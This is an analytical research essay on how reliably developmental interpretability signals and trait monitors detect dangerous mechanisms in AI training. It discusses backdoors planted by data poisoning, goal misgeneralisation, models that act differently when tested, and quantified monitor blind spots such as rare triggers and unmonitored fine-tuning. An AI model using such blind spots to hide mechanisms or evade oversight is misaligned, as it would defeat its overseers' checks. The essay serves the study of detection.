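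One way to look for smaller patterns is to raise the inverse temperature, β, which Chen and Murfet interpret as setting the resolution of the measurement. At a low β, the draws range widely and small modes hardly affect them. As β rises, the same small difference in loss influences the draws more, so rarer word pairs begin to count towards the estimate. In the bound, a higher β requires smaller A and B to keep the two estimates equally close, so fewer modes can be discarded.

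The original theory recommends β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ would then be about 72,000, and the pattern in the example could add up to 0.36, or somewhat less because the draws would stay closer to w*. The Pythia-6.9B setting of 10 is thousands of times lower. Researchers choose such low values because SGLD is more stable there, but they lose a great deal of resolution. A higher β also conflicts with the smoothness condition. With γ at 300 and M at 20, the theorem holds only while nβ is below 15. Chen and Murfet note that researchers have varied β mainly to find settings that work and have not yet studied its effect on transformers in much depth. Readers need the value of nβ to judge what size of pattern a null result rules out.

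The theorem covers only LLC estimates. Per-token susceptibilities should register rare patterns somewhat better because they use the loss on the rare token itself. But the sample has to include that token, and even the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues used could easily contain no example of a one-in-a-million pattern. The other quantity in the covariance, φ, is still a rise in the average loss, so how clearly a rare mechanism registers will depend partly on whether its weights also matter for ordinary text.

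Gordon and colleagues also show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes of the data. They expect the response to a mode to be close to zero before the network has developed any structure for it, and to grow as that structure forms. A developmental monitor could therefore treat a growing response as evidence that structure is forming. A response near zero is weaker evidence that structure is absent, because it could also come from a structure that hardly affects the average loss.

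Researchers could avoid much of the dilution by measuring the loss on data rich in the pattern, so that p is large. This would work well for a mechanism they already suspect, but the signals would no longer be task-agnostic.

### Results from larger models

According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied LLC estimation and related methods to Pythia-6.9B and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Susceptibilities cost more to measure as the number of components grows, because each component needs its own set of draws. Baker and colleagues measured all 384 attention heads in each of two other Pythia models, at a single checkpoint per model. This cost about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

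Establishing a null signal takes many checkpoints. Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints, and measuring all of them at $5,000 each would cost about $770,000. Teams can save money by measuring fewer heads or spacing the checkpoints more widely, but both reduce coverage. For their 3-million-parameter network, Baker and colleagues used 29 checkpoints, mostly from early in training, and the last two were almost 10,000 steps apart. They see no fundamental obstacle to scaling to models with 10 billion parameters. They are less sure that the analysis will reveal the more complicated structures of larger models, and they don't expect principal component analysis to be enough on its own.

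Scale also makes the sampling less reliable. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The loss that far from w* may be uninformative about the trained network. When they strengthened the pull towards w* enough to preserve the predictions, the draws depended almost entirely on that pull. An LLC curve measured with the stronger pull could therefore be flat because the estimate barely depends on the loss.

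To get around this, they varied one component at a time and kept the draws inside a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They also calculated each component's Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions change when its weights move slightly. They did this for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 checkpoints, and compared the results with a five-stage circuit for matching nested brackets, which they had identified separately by intervening on the model's internal activity. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets only partially and gradually, so the comparison also tests whether geometric signals can track a mechanism that has no sharp onset.

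Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total Fisher information tracked changes in its causal effect on the model's predictions, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But much of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, which is weak evidence about any particular component. A count of the directions in which a component's weights could not move freely is closer to the LLC, and it was more specific. It followed changes in causal effect across all the components, but not the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed. A team relying on that count could therefore have reported a null while a known mechanism was gaining influence over the model's output.

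## What a method without a predefined target covers and misses

Even a very sensitive signal will miss a mechanism if researchers measure in the wrong place, and detecting a change is little use if they misunderstand it. Premise 3 of the argument is that the measurement covered the data, components and training times where a dangerous mechanism would appear. Premise 4 is that researchers would have recognised the change as a sign of danger. Task-agnostic methods help with part of premise 3, because they can reveal mechanisms that nobody thought to look for, but they help much less with premise 4.

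### Finding what nobody looked for

Most safety tests, such as those for sycophancy, target a behaviour that someone has already thought of, so a model could pass every existing test while developing a problem that nobody has anticipated. Hoogland expects that analysing susceptibilities will let researchers discover much of a network's structure automatically. Hoogland also argues that focusing on transitions could simplify the task, since there may be far fewer transitions than possible trained networks. For example, twenty independent yes-or-no transitions could lead to about a million different networks, but researchers would have only twenty events to explain.

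The best example of an unplanned discovery is in *Embryology of a Language Model*, by Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025). They studied the small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token, taken in context, has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The team calculated these for 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They then mapped the tokens at four checkpoints (steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900) using UMAP, which places points with similar values close together in two or three dimensions.

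The map of the trained network is long and thin because one combination of heads accounts for 95% of the variation. The team coloured each token by category, such as numbers, word beginnings or tokens that complete a repeated sequence. The colours were mixed at step 900 but formed stripes by the end, and the team named the result the "rainbow serpent". The shape also thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction circuit was forming, and the tokens that complete repeated sequences gathered along one side. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could have noticed this change and investigated it.

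The unexpected discovery concerned spacing tokens, which are spaces, tabs and line breaks. By step 9,000, a group of them had separated from the body. By step 17,500 it had rejoined the body at one end, and at the end of training it stuck out as a "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, as happens in indented code. The number they follow increases towards the edge, where it reaches hundreds for some tokens. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network had developed a way to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, possibly using many heads at once, but they don't yet know how it works. A search for a small circuit could easily have missed it, since no small group of heads obviously produces it.

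UMAP can create misleading shapes, so the team redrew the maps with many settings and kept only the shapes that appeared in all of them. They also averaged the original susceptibilities, without using the map, and found that the average changed with the number of preceding spaces. A fin appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts. These results are good evidence that the network responds differently to long runs of spaces. They are weaker evidence for a distinct counting mechanism, because nobody has identified the computation.

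The discovery also involved some prior assumptions. The researchers had defined eight categories beforehand, including spacing, so these tokens had their own colour. Without that colour, the team would still have seen something sticking out of the body, but they might have taken longer to identify it.

Gordon and colleagues found their groups without such categories, using an algorithm that looks for sets of tokens whose susceptibilities are close to each other and far from the rest. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, it found 510 clusters. The same token often appeared in different clusters depending on its function. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication was in a different cluster from an asterisk that marks italics. They compared the clusters with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, few of which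 are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510.

These two very different methods often agree, which suggests that many of the clusters reflect real structure. But the match rate doesn't show how much either method misses. The autoencoder features came from a larger model, and a token can belong to only one cluster even if several patterns help to predict it. Full stops at the end of ordinary sentences formed a recognisable group on the map, but the team lists no cluster for them.

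Larger models yielded only 241 to 358 clusters, although one would expect them to have learned more patterns. The clusters from Pythia-14M still held together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the patterns had not disappeared. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier, and that responses to more patterns may blur together. The lower count therefore probably does not mean that larger models have fewer mechanisms. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

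### Four choices that limit coverage

Researchers who don't predefine a target still have to choose the data, the network components, the checkpoints and the smallest pattern they will try to detect. Each choice can unintentionally exclude a dangerous mechanism.

The data are the easiest to analyse. If a pattern occurs with probability p at each position, the chance that a random sample of N tokens contains no example is:

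P(no example) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For a one-in-a-million pattern and a sample of a million tokens, this gives the 37% chance of missing the pattern mentioned earlier. The chance would be 77% with the 260,000 tokens in the *Embryology* maps and 46% with Gordon and colleagues' 780,000. Measuring more heads or checkpoints would not help if the pattern is missing from the sample.

One example is also unlikely to be enough. The smallest cluster that Gordon and colleagues show contains 60 tokens. A sample of a million tokens has about a 0.4% chance of containing at least five examples of the one-in-a-million pattern, and researchers would need 60 million tokens to expect 60 examples. Other methods can use far more data. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier study that trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion data points, about ten thousand times as many as they used.

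Researchers can improve the odds by oversampling rare kinds of text. Both teams took equal numbers of tokens from 13 kinds of text, which gives small categories, such as grant applications, more than their natural share. This helps if a dangerous mechanism acts on one of those 13 kinds, but not if it acts only on text that nobody thought to include, such as long conversations in which the model controls a computer.

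The choice of components matters for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues measured only attention heads, though they note that the same analysis would work for other weights, such as those that convert tokens into internal activity. Gordon and colleagues also measured only attention heads, although their model also has feed-forward blocks. A mechanism in those blocks might still affect the susceptibility of a head that supplies it with information, but the effect could be weak. A null result from such a study therefore applies mainly to the attention heads.

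The effect of checkpoint spacing depends on whether a structure is temporary or permanent. If a temporary structure lasts for 200 steps and a team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the team has an 80% chance of missing it. A permanent structure will still be there at the next checkpoint, so wide spacing mostly makes it harder to tell when it formed and what else changed at the same time. A mechanism has to survive until the end of training to be dangerous in the released model, so researchers can accept missing some temporary changes unless a temporary change is the only sign of the mechanism they know how to recognise.

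The spacing fin shows how this could happen. In two of the four networks, the group of spacing tokens was detached from the body at an intermediate checkpoint. In the other two, the team never saw it detached, although the fin was there at the end. They don't know why, but the networks may have developed differently, or the detachment may have fallen between checkpoints. A monitor that relied on detachment to detect the fin would have given a false null for two of the four networks.

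The last choice is resolution, the smallest pattern that an analysis can separate from its surroundings. A standard way to simplify the *Embryology* data would be to keep only the three combinations of heads that account for the most variation, 98.4% in total. But Wang and colleagues found that the fin was not visible in a plot of these three, so the information that separates it lies in the remaining 1.6%.

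Precautions against false alarms also make small patterns harder to detect. UMAP compares each point with a chosen number of its neighbours, and the team varied this number from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000. At the upper end, a group of 60 unusual tokens would probably disappear, because most of each token's neighbours would come from outside the group. The team dismissed anything that did not appear at every setting, which made the fin more credible but left little chance of finding a rare pattern. The sampling temperature also limits what the method can detect, as Chen and Murfet's theorem shows for LLC estimates.

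Four fairly good choices can still leave a large gap in coverage. Suppose each choice independently has an 80% chance of including a given dangerous mechanism. The chance that all four include it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the blind share is about 59%. With the error rates used earlier (m = 0.05 and f = 0.2), a null would lower a 10% prior only to about 6.4%. The independence assumption is too pessimistic if the same mechanisms tend to fall outside several of the choices at once. But if a team reports only its best figure, such as a large number of heads, readers can't judge its other choices.

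### Changes that nobody can explain

Even if a mechanism falls within the method's coverage and the signal moves, researchers still have to interpret the movement. Hoogland and colleagues stress this about the LLC, which can reveal a change without any prior understanding of the mechanism. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into stages, and looked for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage. They found no significant changes in the fifth stage of their language model, which lasted from about step 17,000 until training ended at step 50,000, or about two-thirds of the run.

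*Embryology*, the later study of the same network, still lists the fifth stage as distinct, with its main developmental changes undetermined. The new maps do show one change in that period, when the spacing fin became attached to the body at its other end. Nobody has shown that this change accounts for the movement in the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues had the same difficulty with another network, which had about 50,000 parameters. It learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its context and predict the next value. Its training also divided into five stages, and again they found no significant changes in the last one.

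The change during the third and fourth stages of that run looked harmless. The LLC fell, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler, and the network's predictions for typical inputs kept improving. The team then tested inputs with unusually large values and found that the network had become worse at learning from them. The LLC had drawn attention to the right period, even though it was not measured on these inputs. But the curve did not show whether the change was for better or worse, so finding the problem depended on the team thinking to test large values.

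A team that cannot explain a change cannot report that every change had a harmless explanation. It can keep investigating or state that it does not know the cause. It is under some pressure to accept the first plausible explanation, especially if the alternative is to delay a release.

A team can still truthfully report that no change matched a known dangerous signature. How much this is worth depends on how often harmless runs contain unexplained changes. Suppose a catalogue covers 40% of dangerous mechanisms and recognises 95% of those it covers, and that every mechanism it fails to recognise leaves an unexplained change. A run in which a dangerous mechanism formed then has a 62% chance of containing an unexplained change but no match:

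0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.62

Suppose also that harmless runs never match the catalogue, but 80% of them contain an unexplained change. The likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.8, or about 0.78, and a 10% prior falls to 7.9%. If only 20% of harmless runs contained an unexplained change, the ratio would be 3.1, and the same report would raise the 10% prior to about 26%, a reason for concern even though nothing had matched the catalogue.

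Both networks that Hoogland and colleagues studied had a stage that nobody could explain, so unexplained changes are probably common at present. A null result based on a catalogue is therefore neither very reassuring nor very alarming. Researchers could make such a result more informative by explaining more of what happens in ordinary runs, because an unexplained change would then stand out.

### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

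Researchers can also feel sure they understand a change and be wrong. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a simple game in which this could happen. A mouse moves around an 11 by 11 grid and gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The longer the mouse takes, the smaller the reward. The mouse and cheese occupy different cells, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible positions.

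The team trained a neural network to control the mouse by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. They measured regret instead of loss. Regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the reward the network earned. A setting called α determined the fraction of episodes in which the cheese appeared in a random cell. In the rest, it was in the top-left corner.

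With α at 0.6, training typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The means come from 25 networks trained from different random starts. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues had predicted this by extending singular learning theory's trade-off between loss and complexity to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss.

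The timing of the change from the first phase to the second was also quite regular. The team fitted a formula to runs with different values of α and of γ, the discount factor that determines how much a delay reduces the reward:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

Its predictions were within about 9% of the actual times. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 980 training steps. Anyone who knew an environment this well could save most checkpoints around the expected transition. In this study, the team first identified the phases from the mouse's behaviour, then measured the LLC at six checkpoints within each. They could do that because they knew the best move in every position, but nobody knows the equivalent for a language model.

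If α is zero, the cheese is always in the corner during training. The network then learns to seek the corner, and the mouse goes there even when the cheese is later somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network has learned a useful skill but applies it to an unintended goal. The training data doesn't separate the two goals, because a mouse that seeks the corner can follow the same paths and earn the same rewards as one that seeks the cheese, so both have zero regret.

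A larger sample would not fix this problem. With the cheese in the corner, the mouse has only 120 possible positions, and a researcher could measure all of them at every training step. They would see the regret fall as the mouse learned to reach the corner, and by the same theory they would expect the LLC to rise. They would probably conclude that the network had learned to find cheese. Premises 1 to 3 would hold, because the unwanted mechanism would have formed in a transition and moved the signal, and the researcher would have measured the change. Premise 4 would fail because the researcher expected exactly this change.

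The gridworld also shows that a null can be a bad sign. In the runs with varied cheese positions, the intended behaviour appeared only in the last transition. Elliott and colleagues note that if they had stopped one of these runs at about step 2,000, the mouse would still have been heading for the corner. The absence of a further transition before that point meant that the network had not yet learned the right goal, though a researcher might have found it reassuring.

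An appendix to the study reports a more encouraging result. For networks trained with varied cheese positions, the team also estimated the LLC using only positions with the cheese in the corner. The second and third phases both have zero regret on these positions, so regret cannot distinguish them. But the LLC often spiked or suddenly changed slope at the transition between them. The LLC can therefore reveal a change in the network even when the behavioural effects lie entirely outside the measured data. This is some of the best evidence that task-agnostic signals can cover more than the data on which researchers calculate them.

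The evidence has two limits. First, the estimates varied much more than those made with the full range of positions, both within a phase and between networks, so a single run could easily mislead. The team thinks better settings might help, but did not test this. Second, the networks' training had included cheese in other places, which favored the second transition. Training with cheese only in the corner does not favor it, and a researcher would notice the missing transition only by comparing the run with others in which the cheese moved.

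Not every change in the LLC indicates a new goal. In every run, the LLC fell gradually during the third phase, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The team attributes this to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A monitor that flagged every change in the LLC as a possible change of goal would raise false alarms here.

The problem becomes much easier once someone has thought of the two possible goals. Wang and Murfet suggest measuring susceptibilities to competing policies, such as "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", to find which training examples favour one over the other. Researchers could then give more weight to the examples that favour the intended goal. Wang and Murfet also propose studying known cases of misalignment and compiling their structural signatures. Both ideas could be useful, but they require researchers to name a target, which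 task-agnostic methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

A related experiment in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) shows another way to recognise the wrong goal. An agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top-right corner, with lava always in the same place. It solved this task consistently but got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The problem was already apparent from the finished tree, so no developmental signal was necessary. Training with varied positions then produced a tree that coped with them. Large neural networks are much harder to read than decision trees, which is one reason researchers look at their development.

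### Rare triggers

A mechanism can also go undetected because it responds only to something that the probe data don't contain. A backdoor, for example, changes the model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. It can therefore be dangerous without affecting any of the text that a team measures.

Very little training data can be enough to create a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were sufficient for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. These documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model.

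At that share, a million random tokens of training text would contain, on average, 1.6 tokens from the malicious documents. A random sample as large as the one in *Embryology* would have about a 66% chance of containing none. One or two would hardly help, because nothing would show that they belong together. To expect 60 such tokens, the size of the smallest cluster that Gordon and colleagues illustrate, researchers would need a sample of about 38 million tokens.

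Coverage could worsen as models grow. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the data. If 250 were also enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up only about one training token in 24 million. This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues did not test models trained on that much text.

These figures assume that the probe data come from the same text as the training data. Many teams would use a standard collection of clean text, which would almost certainly not contain the trigger, however large it was. Sampling from the training data is therefore better, but it still cannot cover a trigger that first appears after release. For example, a model that behaved well only when its input looked like a test might react to many ordinary signs of real use, and the training data might contain none of them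 in a recognisable form.

A backdoor, like other rare mechanisms, could still affect a developmental signal by disturbing weights used for ordinary text. This is more plausible given the gridworld result, where the LLC changed during a transition that had no effect on the measured behaviour. But that transition nearly tripled the network's mean LLC on the full range of positions, and a backdoor would probably be a much smaller addition to a language model. A team that hasn't tested its method on known backdoors has little basis for claiming that the method would detect one.

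### Behaviour that arises after monitoring ends

A null result covers only the stretch of training that researchers monitored. If a company monitors pre-training and then fine-tunes the model for several more weeks, the null is not evidence about mechanisms that formed in those weeks. The experiments on emergent misalignment produced harmful behaviour in a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, so even a short unmonitored stretch can matter. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors introduced during fine-tuning depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, as in pre-training.

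A developer can extend monitoring to its own fine-tuning, but usually not to other people's. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further without telling the developer, and they may keep no checkpoints. A null result from the original training run remains accurate for the original model but doesn't cover the fine-tuned version.

Some behaviour arises without further training. Hoogland and colleagues' regression network can make predictions for a linear relationship that wasn't in its training data, after seeing a few examples in its context. Someone with every checkpoint would find the stage in which the network learned to do this, but would find no change for each new relationship, because the network's weights stay the same while it processes the examples.

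The same is true of a language model that starts to behave badly because of a long document, a set of instructions or an earlier part of a conversation. The mechanism that makes this possible formed during training, so a developmental signal might well have registered it. But that mechanism may be the general ability to learn from context, which researchers expect and want the model to have. They have to test the model with many different inputs or watch how it behaves in use to find out which contexts lead to harm.

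## Measuring how often the method misses a known mechanism

The calculations so far use an assumed miss rate, usually 5%. Researchers can measure the rate by planting known mechanisms in test models and counting how many the method misses.

### How to run the test

A team would start from a training run like the one it wants to monitor and repeat it many times, each time adding data that teach a known mechanism, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Before counting misses, the team should test each model's behaviour to confirm that the mechanism formed. If it didn't, there was nothing to detect, so a null result doesn't count as a miss.

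The team also needs control runs without the planted mechanism to measure false alarms. If only the planted runs contain extra data, the method may be detecting the extra training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, designed a good control for this. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question in a set of dangerous answers about extreme sports. They then fine-tuned four models on each kind of answer with three random seeds, for 24 runs in total. Both conditions used the same 1,000 questions and differed only in what the answers recommended. In two of the models, harmless fine-tuning shifted the internal activity 72% and 65% as far as dangerous fine-tuning did. A monitor that measured only the size of the shift could easily have confused harmless fine-tuning with dangerous fine-tuning.

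The people who read the signal shouldn't know which runs contain a planted mechanism, and they should decide in advance what counts as a detection. Otherwise they can keep looking until they find a fluctuation near the right step. In an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, described in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four blinded teams discovered the objective hidden in a model, but all four studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence about how often auditors miss such objectives in general. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues automated part of this process. One language model, which wasn't told the planted behaviour, guessed it from an interpretability tool's output, and another, which was told, graded the guess. This makes it practical to test dozens of models.

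Finally, the team should make the mechanism rarer and smaller until the method fails. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) offers some precedent, having found that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. The point where detection fails is probably the most useful result, because readers then know roughly how small a mechanism a null result can rule out.

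### How many plants are enough?

Suppose a team plants 30 mechanisms and the method finds them all. The miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is m, the probability of finding all n plants is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on m with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the method finds all 30 planted mechanisms, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5%. To lower the limit to 5%, the team would need 59 planted mechanisms without a miss, and for 1% it would need 299. A single miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%. A team that expects one miss needs about 470 planted mechanisms for a limit of 1%.

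The same formula applies to false alarms, so 30 controls without an alarm limit the false-alarm rate f to about 10%. Combining the two limits gives a likelihood ratio of at most 0.095/0.905, or about 0.10, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. After a perfect score on 60 training runs, a null result would therefore justify lowering a 10% prior to about 1.2%, but only for mechanisms like the planted ones.

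An invented example shows why the results for different kinds of plant should stay separate. Suppose the team plants 30 mechanisms at each of three levels of rarity and gets no false alarms in 30 controls:

| How often the pattern occurs | Misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Upper limit on likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 0 of 30 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 4 of 30 | 28% | 0.31 |
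| Once in 100,000 tokens | 22 of 30 | 86% | 0.95 |

A null result from this method is fairly strong evidence against the most common patterns and almost no evidence against the rarest. Reporting only the pooled miss rate of 29% would hide this difference.

The formula also assumes that the plants are independent. Thirty checkpoints from one run do not count as 30 independent plants, and 30 random seeds of one training recipe may not either. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained some of their models on the same data in a different order, the planted behaviour usually remained about as easy to detect. Changing the training method affected detection much more. A team that varies only the seed could therefore estimate the miss rate precisely for one recipe but learn little about others.

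### A worked example from the gridworld

The mouse-and-cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues provides numbers for an example, although they did not design it as a test of miss rates. The mean LLC was 126 (standard deviation 47) in the corner-seeking phase and 329 (standard deviation 85) in the cheese-seeking phase. Let cheese-seeking stand in for the mechanism of interest, and suppose a researcher reports a null whenever the LLC is below 200. If both sets of values follow a normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

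miss rate = Φ((200 − 329)/85) ≈ 6.5%

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((200 − 126)/47) ≈ 5.8%

likelihood ratio of a null ≈ 0.065/0.942 ≈ 0.07

A researcher who thought it equally likely that the network had or hadn't learned to seek the cheese would lower the probability to about 6.5% after a null. The result depends on the cut:

| Cut | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a null |
|---|---|---|---|
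| 150 | 1.8% | 30% | 0.03 |
| 200 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 0.07 |
| 250 | 18% | 0.4% | 0.18 |

Lowering the cutoff makes a null result stronger evidence that the mechanism is absent, but it makes an alarm weaker evidence that the mechanism is present. A team that mainly wants informative nulls might choose a cutoff of 150 and accept that nearly a third of its harmless runs will need investigation.

This arithmetic is illustrative. It describes a toy model with known phases, and it judges the cuts on the same data used to choose them. The figures are also uncertain because they come from only 25 networks. If the true mean in the last phase were one standard error lower and the true standard deviation one standard error higher, the miss rate at a cut of 200 would be about 13%. However, a real monitor would compare each network with its own earlier checkpoints, which might work better than using one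 cut for every network.

### Monitors with published error rates

The closest real test of a method that follows checkpoints comes from Nghiem and colleagues. Their monitor tracks seven traits chosen in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model instructions that either embodied or contradicted it, and used the average difference in internal activity as the trait's direction. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction since the start. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

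The monitor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others, using three seeds and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a random safe one, was 0.989. The likelihood ratio of a null result is about 0.019, which would lower a 10% prior probability that a checkpoint is dangerous to about 0.2%.

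A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of safe ones, so a dangerous checkpoint was 0.56 times as likely as a safe one to go unflagged. Barez and colleagues write that a loss curve without a bump is not evidence that no transition occurred. In this experiment, the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a checkpoint was safe.

The 217 dangerous checkpoints come from only 24 runs. The team allowed for this by resampling whole runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the miss rate. The monitor eventually raised the alarm in all 24 runs, so counting runs instead of checkpoints gives an upper bound of about 12% on the miss rate per run. If the three seeds for each combination of model and dataset tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only eight independent cases, and the upper bound rises to about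 31%.

Much of the monitor's success depended on choosing relevant traits. The miss rate rose to 36.9% when the team replaced them with seven unrelated ones, such as formality and humour, and to 43.9% with random directions. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which nobody had selected for relevance to safety, gave a miss rate of 31.8% at best. All of these alternatives used the same labelled runs for calibration, so a fully task-agnostic method would have even less information.

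The error rates also rose when conditions changed. The monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of a small adapter. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so a null result there would have carried no evidential weight. Recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on runs that started from a misaligned model, and recalibration did not fully fix this.

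The method also usually gave no advance warning. It flagged a problem before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four of the 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is therefore mainly a low-resource way to decide when to run behavioural tests. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on deliberately hidden backdoors, where behavioural tests are least likely to help.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested backdoors with a method that needs no named trait or known trigger. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the directions in which the difference is largest. As the model processes text, they measure how closely its internal activity aligns with each direction and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. Across nine setups, the method caught between 56% and 100% of completions with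 a trigger present, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.04% on ordinary conversations.

The method's miss rate depended heavily on how the backdoor was trained. For one composite trigger, the miss rate was 0% when fine-tuning used a small adapter and 44% when fine-tuning changed all the weights. The method also missed a third of completions for another backdoor, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the text used to set the normal range. It missed far fewer with different trigger words.

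These figures don't transfer directly to developmental signals, because the method flags inputs rather than checkpoints. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that when they audit a model using ordinary conversations, they cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

### Where the LLC and susceptibilities stand

Nobody appears to have published a miss rate for either the LLC or susceptibilities on planted dangerous mechanisms. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as "largely retrospective", because researchers have matched changes in the curve to known events only after training. Researchers have not yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

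Interpreting a null requires a count of how often the method misses known mechanisms, though it doesn't require prediction. Retrospective studies are poorly suited to providing this count because researchers usually start with a change in the curve and look for its cause. A study that starts this way would never include a mechanism that left the curve unchanged.

Wang and Murfet come closer to a planted test. They trained small language models, giving the tokens most associated with induction 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, with four models for each setting. At zero weight, induction heads almost never formed, and the susceptibilities for repeated text were about a tenth of their normal size. At double and quadruple weight, the heads formed sooner and the susceptibilities rose sooner.

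They also planted a new structure by replacing about half of all closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50, hoping the network would treat these runs as it treats long runs of spaces. A new fin appeared on the susceptibility map, with tokens arranged by the number of brackets before them.

These experiments are good evidence that susceptibilities respond to real changes in structure. They don't provide a miss rate for dangerous mechanisms, because the team knew what to look for and the patterns were harmless and fairly common. The networks also had only 3 million parameters.

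The same experiments show that people can change the signal by changing the data, sometimes by accident. Suppressing induction also changed the susceptibilities for numbers and word endings. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet added examples meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell for all the networks, and most for those that used the nesting rule. More of the retrained networks learned the nesting rule, as intended, but not because the counting rule's LLC had risen. A miss rate measured with one data mixture may therefore not hold for another. Wang and Murfet did not test whether someone could suppress the signal while leaving the mechanism in place, which would be a more serious problem for null results.

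Some evidence suggests that the sampling behind both signals can expose backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) vary a model's weights slightly, much as in LLC estimation, and record how the loss on each input changes. These changes closely follow those for a set of trusted examples when the input is normal, but much less closely when it activates a backdoor. In language models, this separated the two kinds of input with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor they tested, including in models trained to disguise their internal activity. Like *Watch the Weights*, the method compares inputs and needs one that contains the trigger.

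They explain this success by arguing that a stealthy mechanism must lie mostly in directions of weight space that are flat for ordinary data, since it would otherwise damage ordinary performance. Flat directions add little or nothing to an LLC measured on that data, so if the argument is right, a well-hidden backdoor is close to the hardest mechanism to detect with an LLC curve measured on clean text.

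Comparing stages of training can reveal a backdoor without its trigger. *Concept Influence* (2026) fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared. The internal features that shifted most between training conditions led to the training examples responsible. This is encouraging, but one success on one model with a planted backdoor is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%.

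### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

The main objection to planted tests is that the mechanisms people worry about would arise on their own, whereas researchers usually plant mechanisms by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow dataset. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with natural ones.

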